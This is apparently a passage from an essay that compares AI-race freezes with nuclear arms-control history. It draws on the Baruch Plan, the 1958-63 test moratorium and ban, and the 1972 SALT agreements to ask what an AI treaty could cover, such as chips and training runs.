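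Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, called the Baruch Plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. He warned that the other side might soon have atomic bombs too, "and perhaps something else". The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, reports that a Soviet physicist advising the delegation complained that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose all inspection. Within weeks Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, then approved Molotov's proposal for permanent inspection bodies. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and he did not slow it down. The American factories at Oak Ridge also kept making as much bomb-grade uranium as they could, according to the Y-12 site's own history.

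The talks on Baruch's proposals were tactical in Zartman's sense. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission endorsed the proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept them from taking effect. American intelligence expected the US monopoly on atomic weapons to last until about 1953, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

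Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet reply to Baruch, later wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. If so, better inspections or a different timetable might not have saved the plan. The Soviet leaders rejected a freeze again in 1964, when the United States was well ahead in missiles. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, writes that they wanted to negotiate only after reaching parity.

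### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

In the autumn of 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. The halt was voluntary and had no inspections. The United States had many more weapons than the other two, and better means of delivering them.

The moratorium on nuclear testing lasted nearly three years. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country would resume testing. The Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months, including the largest explosion ever made. A series that large takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have been preparing during the moratorium. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks after the first Soviet test, and in the atmosphere the following April. President Kennedy said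 he had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

Because the pause let both sides keep their laboratories busy, both still wanted to get ahead, and the way it ended destroyed trust. Yet in August 1963, less than two years later, and after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the same three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, writes that Khrushchev's failure in Cuba persuaded him that confrontation could achieve nothing more. Kennedy had come to realise that a first strike would not save the United States from devastating retaliation.

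The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed after the Cuban missile crisis, is the best case for the idea that a narrow escape can bring rivals to an agreement. But it did not end the American hope of superiority. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Senate that the ban could widen the American lead, because it allowed underground tests and the United States was better at them. He was trying to win over sceptical senators and may have exaggerated, but he also told the West German chancellor privately that both their countries should keep expanding their forces. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out about two-thirds of their nuclear tests after signing the treaty.

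Cameron adds that the two sides could agree partly because both wanted to keep West Germany from getting the bomb, and a ban on atmospheric tests would make developing one harder for any newcomer that signed. The treaty limited the two leading rivals less than it limited everyone behind them. The US-China talks on keeping powerful AI models away from criminals and terrorists rest on a similar shared interest.

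### What the 1972 agreements froze

In May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, the result of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

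| In 1972 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers allowed | 1,054 | About 1,600 |
| Submarine launchers allowed | 656 | 740 |
| Warheads on these missiles | About 5,900 | About 3,700 |

The United States had fewer launchers but more warheads, because it had begun to equip its missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to send several warheads to different targets. Both sides could have more submarine launchers if they dismantled older missiles. The warhead figures come from a letter by Alexander Haig, the deputy national security adviser, which Kieninger cites.

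This gap in the agreement undermined the logic of the freeze. As Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* explains, an attacker would want about two warheads for every missile silo, to allow for failures and misses. If two sides have 1,000 single-warhead missiles each, neither can destroy all the other's silos in a first strike, because that would take 2,000 missiles. But if each missile carries ten warheads, 200 missiles are enough, leaving the attacker with 800. Equal numbers of launchers can then encourage a first strike instead of discouraging one.

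### Whether the signatories had given up on winning

On the traditional reading, the two sides signed because parity had convinced them that neither could win. By 1972 both had more than enough weapons to absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker. *The New Balance in Asia* recounts that Nixon had realised the Soviet Union was roughly equal in strategic weapons and too strong to be "pushed around". That June, Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, told senators that both countries were learning that extra weapons did not always bring more "usable political strength". This reading fits ripeness theory well, because Moscow had refused a freeze when it was behind and accepted one after catching up.

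Kissinger's briefing to the same senators also supports a very different reading. He said the agreement had confined the competition to technology, where the United States had "a significant advantage", and he was confident that the American lead in warheads would last until the agreement expired. He had been blunter in a secret cable during the Moscow summit, *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. He wrote that the agreement "stops nothing on our side that we had planned" and would hold back Soviet missile numbers for five years, after which the United States could start adding new Trident submarines.

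Kissinger wrote the cable to help Haig answer a hostile senator, so he had a motive to play down what the United States had given up. He had an equally good motive to talk about mutual restraint when he asked senators to approve the agreements. The Nixon administration's actions are better evidence than either statement. It kept developing a larger land-based missile, a new submarine-launched missile and a new bomber.

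The historian John Maurer develops the second reading in his book *Competitive Arms Control*, arguing that American leaders used the talks to steer the nuclear competition towards American strengths. In his article on the ABM Treaty, he shows that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, believed American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better missile defence than any the Soviet Union could build. In 1969 they wanted 12 missile defence sites. The Senate approved the first phase, two sites, only on the vice-president's tie-breaking vote, and Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest any time soon. They then supported a strict limit on missile defences, which would hold the Soviet Union to whatever Congress allowed the United States.

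When Congress seemed ready to pay for more sites, Laird and Packard regretted the offer and pushed for four American sites to one Soviet site. Nixon and Kissinger eventually decided that the Soviet Union would accept only equal numbers. But the treaty did not restrict research, permitted some testing, and allowed either side to withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, saw it as a permanent limit on a dangerous technology, while Laird and Packard saw it as a way to hold off Soviet defences until American technology and politics were ready. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

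Brendan Green went further in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), which Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues debated in *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11* (2021). Green argues that the ability to retaliate after any attack was fragile. He is attacking the theory that more weapons are pointless once both sides have that ability. A former senior intelligence official told him that in the 1970s the United States could have destroyed every Soviet missile submarine at sea "on a signal". Even if an American president would never have tried it, Soviet leaders who doubted their own ability to retaliate might behave more cautiously and spend more on protecting their forces, while American allies would feel safer. The United States could therefore benefit from competing for an edge without ever escaping the stalemate. Because Congress resisted larger forces and the country was good at technology, it had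 reason to limit numbers and compete on quality.

Charles Glaser, one of the reviewers, replied that the United States could always retaliate, that the Soviet Union probably could too, and that making a rival uncertain brings only small benefits. Fiona Cunningham found little sign that U.S. leaders had thought through how a better arsenal would help them in a crisis if Soviet missiles could still destroy American cities. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, accused Green of arguing against a straw man. These are serious objections to the claim that the competition made sense, but they matter less for ripeness theory, which depends on what leaders believed. Green's documents show that several administrations believed an advantage was worth having.

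The American pursuit of advantage was less planned than this may suggest. The National Security Archive notes that the treaty's tight limits on missile defence were not what Kissinger had in mind in 1969. Congress and the Vietnam War pushed the administration towards a settlement. A biography of the negotiator Paul Nitze, in its chapter *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, suggests that Nixon and Kissinger wanted a deal to improve relations and cared little about the details. Soviet aims are even less clear. Green suspects that Moscow was less eager than Washington to escape the stalemate but was not indifferent, and Maurer calls the evidence on its motives limited and mixed.

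Both readings are partly right because they concern different contests. Nixon and Kissinger had largely given up on winning a nuclear war, but they still hoped to win the arms race, or at least to lead it. Ripeness theory does not distinguish between the two kinds of contest, because most of the wars Zartman studied had no contest separate from the fighting.

If leaders can sign binding limits while they still hope for superiority, then a serious agreement does not always require a perceived stalemate. A defender of the theory could dismiss the Interim Agreement as not serious, since by Kissinger's account the United States gave up nothing it had planned. The ABM Treaty is much harder to dismiss, because it kept both countries from building a nationwide missile defence for three decades. When Laird and Packard first supported a limit, they felt blocked by Congress rather than by the Soviet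 Union, and they expected the obstacle to be temporary. The belief that victory was out of reach for now was evidently enough for a treaty with an exit clause.

The hope of an edge did not last long. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Some American intelligence analysts projected as many as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. Kieninger therefore calls the decision to leave MIRVs out a self-defeating mistake. American hawks who had feared losing superiority began to worry about a Soviet first strike.

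### What carries over to AI

| Freeze | Who was ahead | What it covered | Where the competition went |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Britain and the United States | Battleships and Pacific bases | Cruisers and other ships |
| 1946 | The United States | Nothing, as the talks failed | Atomic bombs |
| 1958–61 | The United States | All nuclear tests | Secret preparations |
| 1963 | The United States | Tests above ground and under water | Underground tests |
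| 1972 | Neither, overall | Launchers and missile defences | Warheads and accuracy |

Smith warned in 1969 that if you leave some weapons unlimited, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". A cap on data centres would likely divert the AI race into algorithms, and each country could sign because it expected to be better at them.

The country that is behind also cares about which gap a freeze preserves. Moscow turned down proposals that would have left it far behind, while Japan accepted a smaller fleet in return for safer waters. China is much further behind in computing power than in models, so Beijing would have more reason to object to a freeze on chips than to one on model capabilities, unless Washington offered something in return.

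Inspectors could count battleships and missile silos, but the most important part of the 1972 arsenals, the warheads on each missile, was hard to count. Satellites and radar could probably detect flight tests of MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads. After testing ended, nobody could tell from outside whether a missile carried one warhead or several, and the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors. Smith wanted to stop testing while a ban could still be verified. According to Green, Nixon's advisers rejected a moratorium because they feared that Congress would never let testing resume, even if the Soviet Union cheated. A finished AI model is even harder to count than a warhead, since anyone who has a copy can make another. Limits on AI would probably have to apply before a model exists, to the chips and training runs that produce it.

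The nuclear balance also changed slowly, which American Diplomacy's *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996) attributes to the amount of money and the number of organisations involved. Even so, the United States went from testing MIRVs to deploying them in the two and a half years it took to negotiate the 1972 agreements. An AI treaty that took as long could easily cover systems that no longer mattered by the time it was finished. At the recent pace, the AI frontier would rise by about 35 points on Epoch AI's index over two and a half years, which is more than the difference between GPT-5 and the best models of November 2026.

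Private companies built many of the ships and missiles, but only governments could order them. Hughes could offer to scrap American battleships because the US Navy owned them. AI companies own their models and sell them to customers around the world, so a government that agreed to a freeze would be giving up the companies' revenue rather than its own, and the companies would lobby against it.

Yet governments depended on domestic support in the Cold War too, and that sometimes made a freeze easier. Laird and Packard agreed to limit missile defences because they thought Congress would not pay for them. Many Americans oppose new data centres. If officials decided that this opposition would stop the United States from building as many as it wanted, they would have a similar reason to seek an agreement holding China to the same limit, even if they still expected to win.
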